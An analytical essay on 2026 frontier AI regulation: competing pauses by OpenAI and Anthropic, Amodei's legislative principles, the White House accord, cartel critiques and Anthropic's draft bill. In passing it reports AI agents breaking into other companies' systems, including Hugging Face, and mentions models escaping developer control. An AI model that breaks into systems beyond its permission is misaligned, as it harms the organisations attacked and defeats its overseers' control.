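OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. But Anthropic, one of those rivals, also slowed down, within about three months of OpenAI. If two evenly matched developers each lose six weeks, neither falls behind the other. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks these two companies dominate the most advanced work and others will find it hard to catch up. If so, each has lost less ground to its main competitor than it implies. The comparison is only rough, because they paused different things at different times.

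Google is a better example of a rival that kept releasing models. That doesn't prove it was careless, since a company can release models often and still test each one properly. In the five-firm industry, anyone who inspected the factories could see which firms had adopted the measure, but nobody has published a comparison of what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic spend on making each model safe. The public evidence counts against the claim that either company is alone, but it is too limited to show which rivals, if any, are saving money by taking less care.

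The companies also influence each other, as Amodei claims. In September he promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as employees, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI within a day. But thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company gives evaluators quite the access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

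### Whether they can afford it

Neither company has shown that safety spending threatens its survival. Anthropic raised 81 billion dollars in its share sale, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that it has had two consecutive profitable quarters. OpenAI is weaker and on course to lose about 14 billion dollars this year, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), though a pause could reduce its losses. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that developers lose money largely because they have to race one another, and that a slower race would let them trim their investments. OpenAI might still lose customers if it slowed down alone, but that would only be a competitive disadvantage. A company that can raise billions from investors must absorb the cost of keeping its agents out of other people's computers.

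Amodei has a different reason for not stopping altogether. He thinks a pause in AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. This is a form of the argument that somebody worse would take the firm's place, and a developer who makes it needs to say in advance how much danger it would consider too much. Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but thezvi objects that he doesn't explain why he expects to notice in time.

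The companies' records make such promises harder to accept. According to ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, each of the three leading developers has gone back on its safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years. Anthropic, for example, dropped its 2023 pledge in February.

### The case for a binding rule

A company with no excuse for carelessness may still be right that its industry needs a law. In November Amodei proposed five principles for one. Developers would have to assess a new model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and officials could block those that posed an unacceptable risk. Evaluators would work inside every leading developer. Developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. And officials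 could stop a developer from training or using models above a given level of capability until its safety and security had improved to match. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that he also said voluntary action by individual companies would not be enough.

His main reason, in a passage The American Conservative quotes to attack it, is that regulation reaches "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Google's conduct supports this argument. Its model broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal made inquiries. If the law had required prompt disclosure, the public and other developers that ran similar tests would have learned of the danger months earlier.

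OpenAI has also asked for a law. On 9 September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four bills then before the California legislature, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026). But the limits Altman and Brockman proposed in November would rest on agreement among the developers. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the two men gave governments no particular role, and did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the limits. OpenAI would measure progress partly by "perplexity", which shows how well a model predicts text. Its own chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

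In the meantime there is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce the accord, but it creates the kind of joint enterprise that the argument from fair play requires. A developer that hired an outside auditor before the accord was following a standard it had chosen for itself. Now that all six have made the same commitment, one that pays for a thorough audit can fairly complain if another hires a friendly auditor and learns nothing.

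The president has shown little interest in going further. Alberto reports that the president rejected Amodei's proposal to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Associated Press reported on the day of the accord that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Amodei foresaw part of this difficulty. He said in September that laws take time and that companies should set standards together while they wait, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

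The public evidence therefore supports the companies' claim that the industry needs a binding rule, but it doesn't show that the state owes them one. Hugging Face and the other organizations that the agents broke into have a much better claim to such a rule than the companies whose agents did it.

### The accusation of a cartel

Critics suspect the leading developers want a law mainly to protect themselves. David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, told them to stop pretending the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Townhall, which quotes him, adds that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can easily absorb but start-ups can't. Amodei answered in November that harming smaller companies "has never been our intent", and that the rules Anthropic supports apply entirely or mainly to the largest developers.

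Anthropic's draft federal bill offers one way to check this. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objects that the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 calculations, although today's most advanced models use about a hundred times as many. But under the framework behind the draft, the rules also depend on the developer's size, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets its computation threshold ten times higher. It also has a separate tier for very large developers, as amuse's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* describes.

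| Proposal | Calculations used to train the model | Size of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | 10^25 | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
| FRONTIER Act, for the continuous outside assessments | More than 10^26 | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |

Amodei's reply is right about small companies, since a garage start-up would be exempt under either proposal. It leaves the question open for medium-sized ones, and the critics' point is stronger just above the lower threshold. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture 1 billion dollars over five years, or 200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. At that price, a developer with revenue of 500 million would spend 40% of it on an evaluator, while one with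 5 billion would spend 4%. A law need not require anything so expensive, but legislators should ask what an evaluator is likely to cost before they choose the threshold.

The cartel charge concerns what competitors may agree to do. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers can discuss safety, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies doubt the idea. Their doubt is reasonable because an agreement to improve products more slowly would let every member spend less on development without fear of being overtaken. Customers would get worse products, and the members would keep the savings even if nobody became safer.

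This objection is much weaker against a law under which a public agency decides what developers must do before they go ahead than against OpenAI's proposal in November for limits that the developers would agree on themselves. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, makes the same distinction. He says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many people in the industry sincerely hold their views about safety, but that governments should not let the companies form a "safety cartel". He points to the EU's AI Act as a better model.

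Critics also doubt that the evaluators would be independent. The American Conservative says that METR has received money from a charity whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and Accenture's contract gives it a reason to keep its client happy. An industry levy could fund the evaluators instead. Amodei's proposal also allows the government to provide evaluators directly, which counts in his favour.

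The timing of Amodei's request has also attracted suspicion. Karpf observes that Amodei wants the industry to slow down while Anthropic is winning, and the researcher Kristy Loke told Tom's Hardware that the calls came just as Chinese models were undercutting American ones on price. But Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, replies that Amodei made similar arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept making them as Anthropic caught up. Amodei also called for testing and auditing in evidence to the US Senate in 2023. He may still have a commercial motive today, and Loke herself thinks that the companies have both commercial and non-commercial motives. But his record makes it unlikely that he invented the danger to protect Anthropic's lead.

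### What the companies ask for in their own drafts

Anthropic's draft bill is a better test of the company's sincerity than its chief executive's essays. Anthropic had been circulating the bill privately in Congress when Politico reported on it in the autumn. According to a summary by Baker Botts, large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to regular review by outside evaluators. The Commerce Department alone could act to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of a disaster that left over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or that did damage worth over $1 billion. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

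Amodei thinks the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did very little economic damage. Under the draft, officials could have used the incident to block OpenAI's model only if they showed that the model was likely to do something far worse soon. But Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) goes too far in saying that the government could not regulate a model that might kill only a few people. The draft's reporting and testing duties would still apply to such a model, and its developer would still be liable for negligence under state law.

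The blogger thezvi calls the draft unacceptable in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* because it overrides more state law than the FRONTIER Act and provides for less enforcement. Charlie Bullock, whom thezvi quotes, agrees that the draft is weaker in important ways but thinks it gives evaluators better access to information. Bullock adds that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit the government's emergency powers for fear that a president would use them against a company he disliked. The export controls that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June may have strengthened that fear, though they had a different legal basis.

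Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft put the company's June proposals into legal language, left out some things Anthropic wants, and didn't cover Amodei's newer ideas about pacing because the company was still working out how to turn them into law. He also promised to revise the section that overrides state laws.

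In his second essay, published after this dispute, Amodei asks for considerably more. He now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and says that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. The liability provision answers Townhall's September complaint that his first essay left out liability. His proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is more than four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted for itself, so the law would make the company change its conduct. The essay is evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, but the draft is evidence against it. The missing evidence is the text its lobbyists have given Congress since 30 November. Mother Jones reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so its lobbyists' requests may matter more than the essay.

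OpenAI's record is similarly mixed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's plan for regulating advanced AI and found that the company had worked out how federal law would override state law in much more detail than how to measure the risks or who would assess them. The rest of the plan depended on that measurement and assessment. Three months later Lehane endorsed the four California bills, which suggests that the company does not oppose state laws as such, and its lobbyists have backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. Google and Meta signed the White House accord, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expressed support for Amodei's September proposal, but signing a voluntary agreement requires little sacrifice. All four companies could supply better evidence by publishing every draft and amendment they give to legislators.
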